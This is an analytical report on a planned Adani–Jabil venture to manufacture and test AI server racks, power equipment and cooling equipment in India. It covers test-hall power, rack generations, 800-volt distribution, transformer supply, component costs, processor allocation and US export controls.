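The connection to the grid has to be larger than the average load. Say that repeat tests after repairs add 30%, cooling and other equipment another 30%, and that the busiest weeks run at one and a half times the average:

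5.5 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.5 ≈ 14 megawatts

A plant making two gigawatts of equipment a year would need about 28 megawatts of power, well above the 17 megawatts AdaniConneX's Chennai campus opened with. If two gigawatts is the total for five years, the plant would need about 5.6 megawatts.

A video by the American server maker Supermicro, machine-transcribed on Coconote, describes a one-megawatt hall for testing racks and clusters. If each test took two days and the next began immediately, such a hall could test about 180 megawatts of equipment a year. The venture would need five or six of these halls for each gigawatt of annual output.

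A two-day test of an example rack worth millions uses 6,240 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost only about Rs 50,000 ($550) at an assumed Rs 8 each. Getting a large connection on time matters far more than this cost. So does a steady supply, because a power cut may force the factory to restart a test. Adani's experience with power stations and transmission lines would be a real advantage here. A site that already has a substation would be better evidence of progress than one with only land.

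### Final assembly or deeper manufacturing

A plant could import finished trays, fit them into cabinets, connect them and test them. It would still need the whole test hall. Its owner could call the racks Indian-made, but most of their value would come from abroad.

If processors and memory make up 80% of the value of a $3 million rack, as in the earlier calculation of consigned parts, everything else is worth $600,000, including the factory's charge. If that charge is 5% of the rack's price, final assembly and testing would add $150,000 of value in India. Also making all the parts except the processors and memory there would raise the figure to at most $600,000, or 20% of the rack's value, far below the 50% that government buyers look for.

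Deeper manufacturing would bring different kinds of work:

- **Building the trays** would employ many more assemblers and create demand for Indian sheet metal, cables and cold plates.
- **Making circuit boards' soldered assemblies** would need several million dollars of machinery for each line and engineers to run it, but fairly few operators.
- **Designing the racks** would keep the most valuable skills in India. It is also the least likely, since Jabil's customers and the chip suppliers do most of that work.

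Nvidia decides much of what other manufacturers can make for its racks. For the GB200, it supplied the complete main board with the GPUs, processor and memory already soldered on, as well as the switch trays and copper backplane, according to Tom's Hardware. An Indian surface-mount line therefore could not have made the most valuable board in that rack, though it could have made boards for power and management. Amazon and Google design their own AI processors and have more freedom to choose who solders the boards around them, so their orders could bring more of this work to India.

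The most sensible course would be to start by building racks from imported trays, then assemble the trays in India, and add surface-mount lines for particular boards once orders are steady. Phone manufacturing in India grew in much the same way, from final assembly towards components. The companies' plan for surface-mount work suggests they want to go beyond final assembly, but they have not said when.

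### What Jabil makes in India and the United States

Jabil's work for AI data centres in India is mainly networking equipment. When Dastoor referred in June to "all the switch gear that we're building in India", he almost certainly meant network switches rather than electrical switchgear, because he was answering a question about networking. In September 2025 Jabil also said it was adding capability in India for customers that make semiconductor equipment.

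Making network switches is useful preparation for building AI racks because switches also need dense circuit boards, fast connections and careful testing, and the newest ones need liquid cooling. But a switch is a single box, so a team that makes switches gets no experience of filling a coolant manifold or running a rack at 130 kilowatts. In June, Dastoor said Jabil's skill with racks had been "proved out in the US".

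That experience comes from several plants. Dastoor credited the Memphis site for the strong demand for racks, and the site also makes electrical switchgear and heat exchangers, according to LSEG. Jabil's work in Mexico for its second hyperscaler seems to have begun with storage. Jabil is designing its North Carolina plant for AI racks, and the staff there could have a year or more of practice by the time an Indian plant opened.

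Jabil would have to transfer at least four things to India:

- assembly instructions, together with the tools that hold parts in position
- test programs, and the records of past faults that help engineers recognise a new one
- people who have built racks before, or Indian staff who have trained with them
- customers' approval, which they normally give to a particular plant and not to the manufacturer as a whole

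Training is the best documented of these. In 2025 Jabil hired and trained more than 700 people as it moved several sites to round-the-clock production, and they became efficient sooner than it had planned. But those recruits joined plants that already had experienced staff. An Indian plant would first have to send its supervisors to Memphis or North Carolina, or bring American engineers to India for the first few months.

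Approval could take longer than training. A hyperscaler will usually want to test trial racks from a new plant before placing a large order, and each failure means another round of tests. The market is also becoming harder for newcomers. Lee (2026) reports in *AI server supply chain ramps up capital, talent, and capacity* that several supply chain sources expect large orders to go increasingly to the biggest manufacturers. The field is already crowded. In July 2026, Nvidia counted more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries in the supply chain for its newest rack. Supermicro's *Rack Integration* puts that company's capacity alone at 5,000 racks of all kinds a month, about four times the 1,280 example racks a month that two gigawatts a year would require.

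### How racks have changed since 130 kilowatts

The 130-kilowatt example rack matches the GB200 NVL72, which manufacturers began shipping in quantity in 2025. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists an operating power of 125–135 kilowatts, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists up to 130. The GB200 is already an old design, as Nvidia followed it with the GB300, and by July 2026 production of the next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was increasing.

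| Rack | Timing | Power per rack | Main changes for a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | Shipping from early 2025 | 125–135 kW | First Nvidia rack with 72 connected GPUs |
| GB300 NVL72 | Shipping from the second half of 2025 | Roughly 120–140 kW | Similar layout, more testing at first |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | In production in 2026 | Roughly 190–230 kW, unofficial | No cables or hoses inside the compute trays, full liquid cooling |
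| Rubin Ultra, in the Kyber rack | Announced for the second half of 2027 | 600 kW, as announced in 2025 | Upright blades, 800-volt direct current |
| Feynman | Announced for 2028 | No figure when announced | Not yet clear |

The Vera Rubin figure comes from *NVL72 drills*, a set of unofficial study notes by regantih, so it is less reliable than the manufacturers' figures for the GB200. Where a rack falls in that range depends on whether the operator sets it for efficiency or for peak performance. The GB300 range comes from ServeTheHome's *Inside the Dell Factory that Builds AI Factories*, which reports what current systems were using during a visit to Dell's rack plant in Franklin. Nvidia announced the Rubin Ultra and Feynman plans in March 2025 and may have revised them since.

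In *NVIDIA GB300 To Feature Enhanced Specifications* (2025), TrendForce expected manufacturers to need extra time for testing and customer approval when moving from GB200 to GB300 racks, even though the change was modest and the two racks look much alike.

Vera Rubin changes the assembly work much more. Nvidia says it has cut the time to assemble a compute tray from hours to one minute by removing the cables, fans and hoses inside it. According to the study notes, the time fell from two hours to about five minutes. At that rate, the 18 compute trays in a rack would take an hour and a half of work instead of 36 hours, or 18 minutes on Nvidia's figure. Some of that work has moved to the factories that make the modules, so the saving for the whole supply chain is smaller. But a plant doing only final assembly would need far fewer people, which weakens both the low-wage case for building in India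 and the promise of thousands of jobs.

The rack's infrastructure has also changed, with a liquid-cooled bus bar and 20 times more energy storage to steady its power supply, according to Nvidia. The rack accepts coolant at 45°C, so in many climates outdoor air can cool the liquid without refrigeration. That would save electricity in an Indian test hall for most of the year, but not on the hottest days in Gujarat, when the air can approach 45°C.

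Nvidia lists five racks for the Vera Rubin platform: the main GPU rack and separate ones for ordinary processors, Groq processors, storage and networking. The networking rack could be a good first product for the venture, since Jabil's Indian staff already make network switches. Other manufacturers offer their own layouts. According to Converge Digest's *Dell unveils Vera Rubin rack supporting 144 GPUs*, Dell's rack holds twice as many GPUs as the NVL72, and moving to the new generation affects power, cooling, rack design and networking at once.

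### Planning a line for racks that do not exist yet

If the venture starts production in fiscal 2028, its first customers will probably order Vera Rubin racks, Rubin Ultra racks or racks of their own design from the same period. The partners would have to order the electrical equipment and pipes for the test hall in 2027, possibly before they see the final specification of those racks.

Higher power per rack does not increase the hall's average load, as long as the factory's output in gigawatts stays the same. It does concentrate that load in fewer places. For one gigawatt a year and a two-day test:

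| Power per rack | Racks a year | Racks on test at once | Power needed at each test position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 kW | 7,700 | 42 | 130 kW |
| 230 kW | 4,350 | 24 | 230 kW |
| 600 kW | 1,670 | 9 | 600 kW |

A hall with 42 positions, each wired and piped for 130 kilowatts, would need new cables and pipes to run even one 600-kilowatt rack at full load, although its total supply would be ample. The partners could avoid this by installing large main feeds and leaving the final connections until a customer's design is settled. Stronger floors, taller doors and wider pipes also add little to the cost of construction but are expensive to install later.

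The change to 800-volt direct current is a bigger risk. Today's power shelves take alternating current and convert it inside the rack. Nvidia plans for future data centres to convert the current outside the rack and deliver it at 800 volts, which allows thinner cables for the same power. The test hall would need different converters, and its technicians would need different safety training because direct current at that voltage can sustain a dangerous arc. Laboratories are already testing such equipment. In early July 2026, BTL completed certification testing of an 800-volt, one-megawatt power rack for the Vera Rubin generation, according to Wang (2026) in *BTL Group completes first HVDC power rack test*.

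Some of the investment would carry over to the next rack generation. Nvidia kept the same rack footprint from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, so a line built for one could handle the other without moving its stations, and customers usually keep buying an older rack for some time after a new one appears. In Franklin, ServeTheHome got the impression that Dell alternates its test rooms, using one for the current generation while it rebuilds another for the next. The venture could do the same with two smaller halls, though one would be out of use during each change.

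## Making the power and cooling equipment

Jabil says it already builds switchgear, transformers, power distribution units (PDUs) and cooling equipment in the United States, so the venture would start with some manufacturing experience. Adani has mostly bought and operated this equipment. There is least evidence of Jabil's own experience with coolant distribution units (CDUs) and transformers. In transformers, the venture would also compete with established Indian manufacturers that are already building new plants.

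### From the grid to the processor

A large data centre usually takes its electricity at a high voltage, such as 220,000 volts, because this lets a fairly thin cable carry a lot of power. The processors run at less than one volt, so the equipment in between lowers the voltage in stages. It also cuts off a circuit safely when something fails.

Large power transformers at a substation lower the supply voltage to 33,000 or 11,000 volts. A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetises the core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in the second, at a voltage that depends on the number of turns in each coil. Smaller transformers beside each computer hall lower the voltage again, to about 415 volts in India.

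Switchgear stands in rows of metal cabinets on both sides of these transformers. Its relays detect faults and trip circuit breakers within a fraction of a second. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) normally sits between the switchgear and the racks, and its batteries carry the load until the backup generators start.

PDUs then divide the supply among the racks. A large PDU is a cabinet on the floor of the hall, and a small one is a strip of metered sockets inside a rack. Many halls also have overhead bus bars so that workers can connect a new rack without laying a new cable. The power shelves in an AI rack then supply its trays with direct current at about 50 volts.

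Small converters on the circuit boards do the last step. A processor that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts takes 1,250 amperes, so the converter has to be within a few centimetres of the chip.

### Why racks are moving to 800 volts

Current is power divided by voltage. For the example rack, which draws 130 kilowatts:

130,000 watts ÷ 50 volts = 2,600 amperes

130,000 watts ÷ 800 volts ≈ 163 amperes

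The power a conductor loses as heat rises with the square of the current. At 800 volts the current is one-sixteenth as large, so the same bus bar loses 1/256 as much power, or the designer can use far less copper.

Suppose a bus bar has a resistance of 20 millionths of an ohm. At 2,600 amperes it would waste about 135 watts, which is tolerable in a 130-kilowatt rack. Nvidia's announced 600-kilowatt rack would draw 12,000 amperes at 50 volts, and the same bar would waste 2,880 watts. At 800 volts the rack would draw 750 amperes and the bar would waste only 11 watts. The higher voltage is therefore close to necessary for the 600-kilowatt rack, though only a convenience for the 130-kilowatt one.

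This change would affect several of the venture's products. Nvidia plans to move the conversion to direct current out of the rack, so the rack would no longer need a PDU that supplies alternating current. The switchgear would also need different breakers. When a breaker's contacts separate, an arc forms between them. Alternating current helps the breaker put out the arc because it falls to zero 100 times a second on India's 50-hertz grid, but a breaker for direct current has to force the arc out.

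A company opening a factory in fiscal 2028 should be wary of investing heavily in today's PDUs for AI racks, though ordinary server racks will probably need PDUs for many years.

### From the processor to the outside air

Almost all the electricity that enters a rack turns into heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant picks up most of it at the cold plates on the processors and flows to the CDU. A heat exchanger there passes the heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids. The rack needs its own loop because dirt from the building's pipes could block the narrow channels in the cold plates.

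The building's loop carries the heat outside. Dry coolers blow outdoor air across the pipes, cooling towers evaporate some water, and chillers refrigerate the loop when the weather is too hot for either. Fans must still cool the parts without cold plates.

The amount of water needed depends on the heat and on how much the water warms up. It takes 4.18 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by 1°C, and a kilowatt is one kilojoule per second. If liquid carries all 130 kilowatts and warms by 10°C:

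130 ÷ (4.18 × 10) ≈ 3.11 kilograms a second

3.11 × 60 ≈ 187 litres a minute

That flow of water would fill a bathtub in about a minute. Removing the same heat with air, also warming by 10°C, would take roughly 3,500 times the volume, or nearly 11 cubic metres per second through a single cabinet. Racks this powerful therefore use liquid cooling.

The table assumes that pure water carries all the heat, but real racks are a little more complicated. If liquid carried only 85% of the heat, the flow would fall to about 159 litres a minute, but fans would still have to remove 19.5 kilowatts, the output of about ten domestic heaters. Many operators also add glycol to the water to protect the pipes, which requires a slightly higher flow.

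| Rack power | Current at 50 volts | Current at 800 volts | Water flow for a 10°C rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 kW | 2,600 A | 163 A | 187 litres a minute |
| 230 kW | 4,600 A | 288 A | 330 litres a minute |
| 600 kW | 12,000 A | 750 A | 861 litres a minute |

If one CDU served ten example racks, it would have to move about 1,870 litres of coolant a minute. A factory making two gigawatts of racks a year would need about 1,540 CDUs to match, or four a day, not counting spares. Even if only a quarter of rack buyers also bought their CDUs from the venture, it would have to make one a day.

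### Skills and certification

The table lists the main skills needed to make each product, some of the usual international standards, and what Jabil has told investors about its own production.

| Equipment | Main skills | Usual standards | Does Jabil make it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Winding coils, stacking steel cores, drying insulation | IEC 60076 | Yes, in the US, according to Dastoor |
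| Switchgear | Sheet metal, copper work, wiring, relay settings | IEC 62271 and IEC 61439 | Yes, in Memphis |
| Bus bars | Cutting, bending, plating and insulating copper | IEC 61439 | Not stated |
| PDUs | Wiring, metering, software | IEC 62368-1 for units inside racks | Yes, in the US, according to Dastoor |
| CDUs | Pumps, pipework, brazing, control software | Electrical safety and pressure rules | Not named, but it makes heat exchangers |
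| Cold plates | Fine machining, brazing, leak testing | Mostly customers' specifications | Yes, through Mikros |

High-voltage equipment is the hardest to certify. A laboratory may short-circuit a sample transformer to see whether the forces bend its coils, or start an arc inside switchgear to check that the doors would protect someone standing in front. A failed test can lead to months of redesign. Buyers in India also expect equipment to meet Indian standards, and some distribution transformers need a licence from the Bureau of Indian Standards.

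To export to the United States, the venture would need a separate range of transformers and switchgear, though it could sell the same AI rack in India and the United States with few changes. American customers generally want a safety mark from a laboratory such as UL, which tests to standards that differ from the international ones. The American grid runs at 60 hertz and India's at 50, and a transformer needs a larger core at the lower frequency for the same voltage.

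Jabil is newer to some of this equipment than Dastoor's "three or four years" might suggest. In September 2025, Jabil told investors that it was "expanding into" low- and medium-voltage switchgear, PDUs and UPS systems. By June 2026, according to LSEG, Dastoor was listing switchgear, transformers, PDUs and thermal management as products Jabil was building in the United States. Transformers were not on the earlier list, and he did not say where in the country Jabil made them or in what sizes.

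Adani Enterprises does not list any of this equipment among its businesses, but the Adani group buys a lot of it. In March 2025 the group ordered transformers and reactors worth Rs 272 crore, or about $30 million, from Transformers and Rectifiers India, according to Power Peak Digest's *TRIL and Ashoka Buildcon secure transmission and transformer contracts* (2025). Adani Energy Solutions, a separate listed company in the group, is India's largest private electricity transmission company. It also has a cooling business, which probably supplies cooling to buildings rather than making the machinery.

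The group's buying experience should help the venture judge what data centre owners need. Adani Enterprises' copper business could also supply metal for bus bars and transformer windings, but the venture would still need expertise in winding transformers.

Adani Enterprises has experience taking a heavy electrical product through certification. IANS's *Adani Group begins production of India's longest wind turbine blade* (2026) reported in November that its subsidiary Adani New Industries had secured certification for a five-megawatt wind turbine, which allowed serial production, and had started making 91.2-metre blades for it at Mundra.

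### What Jabil bought with Hanley and Mikros

Jabil completed its purchase of Hanley Energy Group on January 2 (Jabil, 2026). It paid about $725 million in cash and may pay up to $58 million more if Hanley's revenue passes agreed thresholds. The price is well above the $500 million Jabil budgeted for its whole expansion in the south-eastern United States, so power equipment is a serious part of its strategy.

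Hanley, founded in 2009, had 850 employees at 13 locations when Jabil bought it. Its headquarters are in Stamullen, Ireland, and in Ashburn, Virginia, in the middle of the world's largest cluster of data centres. It designs, supplies, installs and commissions power systems that run from the grid to the rack. I-Connect007's *Jabil Announces Definitive Agreement to Acquire Hanley Energy Group* (2025) gives projected annual revenue of $350–400 million, so Jabil paid roughly twice that.

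In acquiring Hanley Energy Group, Jabil was buying engineers and site crews as much as factories. EMSNow's *Jabil Announces Definitive Agreement to Acquire Hanley Energy Group* quotes Ed Bailey, a Jabil technology chief, on the value of Hanley's consulting, deployment, commissioning and field support. These skills would be useful to the Indian venture, which has promised to install and commission equipment. But the people who have them are based mainly in Ireland and the United States, so the venture would have to train Indian crews or pay for visiting ones.

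Adani and Jabil could end up negotiating over maintenance. Dastoor told analysts that Jabil also maintains data centre equipment, which brings in recurring revenue. Evertiq does not mention maintenance in its report of the October plan. Jabil might want to keep that work for Hanley, which it owns outright.

Mikros Technologies, a much more specialised business, makes cold plates with microchannels, very narrow passages that bring a lot of liquid into contact with hot metal. Jabil bought the New Hampshire company, which has more than 30 years' experience in cooling, on October 1, 2024 (Jabil, 2024). Jabil says the plates can remove more than 1,000 watts per square centimetre. An AI processor that gives off 1,200 watts from 16 square centimetres of silicon averages 75 watts per square centimetre. The extra capacity is useful because some spots on a chip run much hotter than the average, and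 later chips will probably run hotter still.

Cold plates are only the first stage of the cooling system. Mikros's technology alone would not give the venture a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which also needs pumps, filters, controls and software that can switch to a spare pump before the chips overheat. Jabil's heat exchanger work in Memphis provides another important part. The "thermal management systems" Dastoor mentioned may include complete CDUs, but a buyer would want a demonstration of a working unit.

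### Owning designs while avoiding product risk

Selling its own power and cooling equipment would expose Jabil to the product and intellectual property risks that Dastoor says it avoids. A contract manufacturer is usually responsible only for bad workmanship, whereas a company that owns a product has to pay to develop it before anyone orders it, defend its patents and pay for repairs if the design is faulty.

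The risk is large for cooling equipment because a cheap part can damage or stop expensive ones. At $3 million each, the ten example racks on a single CDU would be worth about $30 million. If a badly fitted valve failed, the manufacturer would expect to pay under either model, but if every valve failed because of a design fault, the owner of the design would face claims from every site that used it.

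Hanley and Mikros both have their own designs, so Jabil has already taken on some of this risk. It can limit the risk by adapting those designs to a customer's specification and having the customer approve the result. When it bought Hanley, Jabil said its strategy was to deliver "custom solutions", which fits this approach. It could also sell cold plates as components for other companies' cooling systems.

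This works well for hyperscalers, which have their own engineers and often their own designs. It works less well for the co-location operators and ordinary businesses that the venture also wants to serve, because they usually buy standard branded products with a published specification and a warranty. To sell to them, the venture would need its own catalogue, and somebody would have to take responsibility for the products. If the venture owned the designs, Jabil would share the risk with Adani Enterprises rather than avoid it.

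The venture also creates a conflict with Jabil's other customers. When Jabil bought Mikros, it said it would offer the technology to equipment brands and other suppliers of liquid cooling. Those companies would compete with the Indian venture's cooling systems and might hesitate to buy a critical part from a company that owns half of a rival.

### Whether a single supplier helps the buyer

In June, Adani Enterprises promised builders a "highly integrated single-source solution", and Dastoor called it a "one-stop shop". The case for a single supplier is strongest where two pieces of equipment connect. A CDU and a rack need matching couplings, flow rates, pressures and control signals. If they come from different suppliers and the rack overheats, each supplier can blame the other. A single supplier can run them together during the full-power test, before they leave the factory, and can't blame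 another supplier if something goes wrong.

Jabil made a similar case in September 2025, when it said that delivering complete racks instead of individual parts shortened its customers' time to deployment, though it gave no figure. The time saving is plausible for racks, because the factory does work that would otherwise happen on site. It is much less certain for transformers, because ordering everything from one company doesn't make a transformer arrive sooner, and a data centre cannot open until its slowest item arrives.

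Buyers also order power equipment and racks at different times. The landlord needs transformers and switchgear during construction, perhaps a year or more before a tenant chooses its racks. The landlord and tenant are often different companies, so the "one stop" would mean separate sales to two customers. The main exception is Adani's own data centres where Adani also buys the racks.

Large buyers have good reasons to avoid depending on one supplier. A strike, a design fault or a dispute between the venture's owners could delay the racks and the power equipment at once. Buyers also lose bargaining power if they can't move part of the order elsewhere.

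Most buyers already have approved vendors, such as Schneider Electric, Eaton and Vertiv, a specialist in data centre power and cooling. The buyers' engineers have tested these vendors' equipment, their technicians know how to repair it, and they keep spare parts for it. A transformer can last 25 years or more, compared with about five years for a rack, so a transformer buyer also has to consider whether a new joint venture will still exist to service it.

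The announced range also includes no UPS systems, batteries or backup generators, so a builder would still need other suppliers for some of the most important equipment in the grey space. Jabil's move into UPS systems could fill part of that gap.

The argument for a single supplier is therefore convincing for a small bundle of racks, CDUs and the power equipment directly attached to them, but weak for the whole building. The venture could sell that bundle first and offer transformers and switchgear separately to buyers who can't get them soon enough elsewhere.

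### Transformer and switchgear supply

Long waits for transformers are the best commercial reason to make them. Wood Mackenzie estimated that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer in the second quarter of 2025, and expected supply that year to fall 30% short of demand. American buyers commonly waited about a year for medium-voltage switchgear. These figures are more than a year old, and manufacturers have been expanding since, so the waits could be shorter by the time an Indian factory opens.

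Adani's March 2025 order gives a rough idea of the wait in India. The supplier was due to complete it by fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2027, so the wait could be up to two years. The order covers a whole package of equipment, so individual transformers may well have arrived sooner. Switchgear is probably quicker to get, since ABB, Siemens and Schneider Electric all make it in India.

The grid can take longer to build than any of this equipment. In July 2026, Adani Energy Solutions won a Rs 8,500 crore transmission project that includes two substations with 10,500 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts) of transformer capacity. One of them will serve the area around Visakhapatnam where Google and others plan data centres. The Pioneer's *Adani Energy Solutions bags Rs 8,500 crore transmission project in Andhra Pradesh* (2026) gives a delivery time of 30 months, which would be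 about January 2029.

Indian transformer makers have responded to the demand with new plants (Energetica India, *CG Power rolls out first transformer from Sehore plant in Madhya Pradesh*, 2026; Power Peak Digest, *Hitachi Energy India to invest Rs 2,000 crore in Gujarat transformer plant*; Mercom India, *Waaree Transpower to Invest ₹1.92 Billion in Transformer Facility*, 2026).

| Company | Planned plant | Timing |
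|---|---|---|
| CG Power | 45,000 MVA of transformers, for 220,000 volts and above | First transformer in September 2026 |
| Waaree Transpower | Rs 192 crore (about $20 million), for up to 400,000 volts | Operating by April 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy | Rs 2,000 crore (a little over $200 million), partly for AI data centres | Complete in fiscal 2028 |

All three plants could be running before the venture makes its first transformer, but they will mainly serve the grid end of the chain. CG Power's plant can make up to 35 transformers a month, averaging about 107 MVA each if the 45,000 MVA is an annual figure. The transformers beside a computer hall are often only about 2.5 MVA. Two gigawatts of racks would need around 1,040 of that size, assuming cooling and other equipment add 30% to the load and the owner installs no spares.

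Smaller transformers would suit the venture better than large ones. They need less factory space and less extreme testing, and the venture could sell them to the same landlords that buy its switchgear. But they are also easier for other manufacturers to make, so the shortage may not last as long.

CG Power's timetable shows that a transformer plant doesn't have to take longer than a rack plant. The company announced its project in January 2025, received land that August and finished the plant's first transformer 13 months later. If Adani Enterprises and Jabil had a site in January 2027 and matched that pace, they could make their first transformer in February 2028, within Jabil's fiscal 2028. But CG Power already had experience making transformers and didn't have to build a rack factory at the same time.

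## Getting chips in and finished racks out

US export rules currently allow AI processors to go to India without a special licence, and India charges no basic customs duty on them. Getting enough processors is harder, because chip designers allocate them to the final buyers rather than to rack assemblers. Exporting is the most uncertain part of the plan. A tariff the US government proposed in November 2026 could cost more per rack than the factory earns from it.

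### What is in the price of a rack

The example rack's $3 million price is for the GB200 generation. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects a Vera Rubin rack to cost large cloud companies about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*. Bernstein estimates $9.1 million for the Vera Rubin rack.

Morgan Stanley's estimate puts each GPU at $55,000 and each of the ordinary processors that work alongside the GPUs at $5,000. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* gives $2,001,600 for memory. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* gives $55,710 for cooling parts, from an earlier Morgan Stanley report.

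| Part of a Vera Rubin rack | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | $3.96 million | 51% |
| 36 ordinary processors | $0.18 million | 2% |
| Memory | $2.00 million | 26% |
| Cooling parts | $0.06 million | 1% |
| Everything else | $1.61 million | 21% |

Processors and memory come to about 79% of the total, close to the 80% assumed in the earlier calculations. But the $55,000 for a GPU may already cover the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside its package, so the table may include that memory twice. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM. At Bernstein's price of $53 a gigabyte, cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, the HBM in a rack costs about $1.1 million. Counting it only once would raise "everything else" to about $2.7 million, or 35% of the rack.

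India could not make all of that either. SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 Component BoM and Power Budget Model* lists circuit boards, connectors and power supplies, as well as switch chips and two kinds of network processor. Indian factories don't make chips like these, and a plant to make them would be a far bigger project than the one Adani and Jabil have proposed.

### How much of the value could be Indian

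Compute trays make up about 90% of a system's cost, according to *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a price guide from the venture capital firm Wing. If a factory imported its trays and still charged the $150,000 of the earlier example, it would add 1.9% of the value of a Vera Rubin rack, down from 5% in that example. If it could charge 5% of the rack's price, it would add $390,000.

Suppose that India also made all the cooling parts and half of "everything else" by value, which is generous for a new supplier base:

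$0.06 million + ($1.61 million ÷ 2) ≈ $0.86 million, or 11% of the rack

The Indian share would be about 13–16% with the factory's charge included. That share could fall even if the factory did the same amount of work, because it also depends on the price of other parts. Memory was about 9% of the cost of the previous generation of racks, and the recent jump in its price has reduced everyone else's percentage of the total.

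In June, Adani Enterprises described the alliance as helping to turn India "from an importer of digital infrastructure into a dominant global manufacturer and exporter". It could do so in terms of gross exports, but India's chip imports would rise too. If final assembly accounts for 2–5% of a rack's value, each $1 billion of exported racks would leave only $20–50 million in India, and the other $950 million or more would pay for imported parts.

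### Who gets the processors

Nvidia designs its GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Demand exceeds supply, so large customers book their processors many months ahead. The process usually runs as follows:

1. A hyperscaler tells Nvidia how many processors it wants and when, and Nvidia decides how many it can have.
2. The hyperscaler divides the work among rack makers it has already approved.
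3. Nvidia or its board suppliers ship the processors to those rack makers, either as consigned parts or as parts the rack maker buys at a price the hyperscaler has negotiated.

Google and Amazon work through their chip partners to reserve manufacturing capacity for the processors they design themselves. In both cases, the supply belongs to the customer before a rack maker is involved.

So the venture does not need its own allocation of processors to serve Jabil's hyperscalers, because any hyperscaler that approves the Indian plant would provide the processors with its order. Without such an approval, a finished factory would not persuade Nvidia to send it any.

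A smaller buyer, such as Adani or Flipkart, that wanted to own the processors in an Indian data centre would have to wait behind far larger Nvidia customers, whether it ordered them itself or through the venture. Vera Rubin racks began shipping in the second half of 2026, and a new factory's first orders would probably arrive well after the largest buyers had received theirs.

If each rack draws 210 kilowatts, the middle of the unofficial range for Vera Rubin, two gigawatts a year would be about 9,500 racks and 690,000 GPUs, more processors than AM Group plans for its entire site. The racks would cost about $74 billion a year, compared with $46 billion for two gigawatts of the example racks, which makes it even less likely that the venture would buy the chips itself.

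### Memory and circuit boards

A memory shortage can delay a rack in two ways. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes into the GPU package before the GPU reaches any server factory, so when HBM is short, Nvidia ships fewer GPUs. The CPUs use a different type of memory, on modules that workers fit into the tray. A shortage of these modules would stop tray assembly even if every other part had arrived.

Advanced circuit boards are a less obvious bottleneck. They have many layers and need special glass cloth and resins to stay flat when hot and carry fast signals cleanly. Only a few companies, mostly in Japan and Taiwan, make the best glass cloth. India makes plenty of simpler boards but few of this grade.

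If money costs 10% a year, a $7.8 million rack costs someone about $2,100 for every day it stands unfinished. For 100 racks waiting a week for one missing part:

$7.8 million × 10% ÷ 365 × 7 × 100 ≈ $1.5 million

Flying racks is cheaper than shipping them by sea once the cost of tying up the buyer's money is included. A crated rack weighing two tonnes would cost about $12,000 to fly at an assumed $6 a kilogram, whereas tying up the buyer's money for 30 days at sea would cost about $64,000. India's distance from American data centres is therefore a minor disadvantage for racks, but a significant one for transformers, which are heavy and cheap by comparison.

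### US export controls on chips sent to India

American controls apply to most advanced AI chips wherever they are made, because chip designers and factories rely on US technology. The current rules come largely from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. (The bureau is part of the US Commerce Department. Following a presidential order, its text uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules used "AI".)

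The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers likely places for smugglers to divert them to China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also restores licence requirements for certain countries in Group D, the bureau's list of countries that raise security concerns. India is not one of the five, and the bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* places it in Groups A and B but not D. An exporter therefore doesn't need a licence simply because the chips are going to India.

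India's position is better than it looked at the start of 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chips worldwide and limited how many could go to countries such as India. The US government never enforced that rule, and the November text formally removes it.

Some restrictions depend on who uses the chips, wherever they are. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. A GPU in a GB200 rack scores about 40,000, so the threshold is about 300 GPUs, or just over four racks. An Indian data centre with one medium-sized Chinese customer could easily exceed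 it.

The larger worry is that India's treatment could change quickly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The bureau also threatens new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. The November rule took effect only three days after the bureau released it. If India joined the list, the factory might still be able to receive chips under an exception for manufacturers that the bureau kept, but its Indian customers could need licences for the finished racks.

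### Sending finished racks to other countries

A controlled chip remains subject to US law after it is put into an Indian-made rack. Many US export rules exempt foreign products with only a small share of US content, but the data centre control does not, according to Morrison Foerster, and an AI rack would contain more than a small share anyway. A shipment from India to a third country is a "re-export" and may need a US licence even though nothing in it passes through the United States.

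| Destination | US licence needed because of the destination? |
|---|---|
| United States | No |
| Germany or Japan | No |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer or its parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| China | Yes, and approval is very unlikely for the newest racks |

Exporters who use the exemption for American buyers must report those shipments. A rack for Google's data centre in Singapore could therefore leave India without a licence, but an identical rack for a Singaporean company would need one. Most of South-East Asia's growth is in those four countries, so the rule makes the venture even more dependent on American hyperscalers. The United Arab Emirates is no longer in Group D, and exports to it appear not to need a licence on this ground.

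The US government has eased its rules on exporting some older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Jabil could not use this policy to supply China from the Indian plant, because the policy applies only to exports from the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

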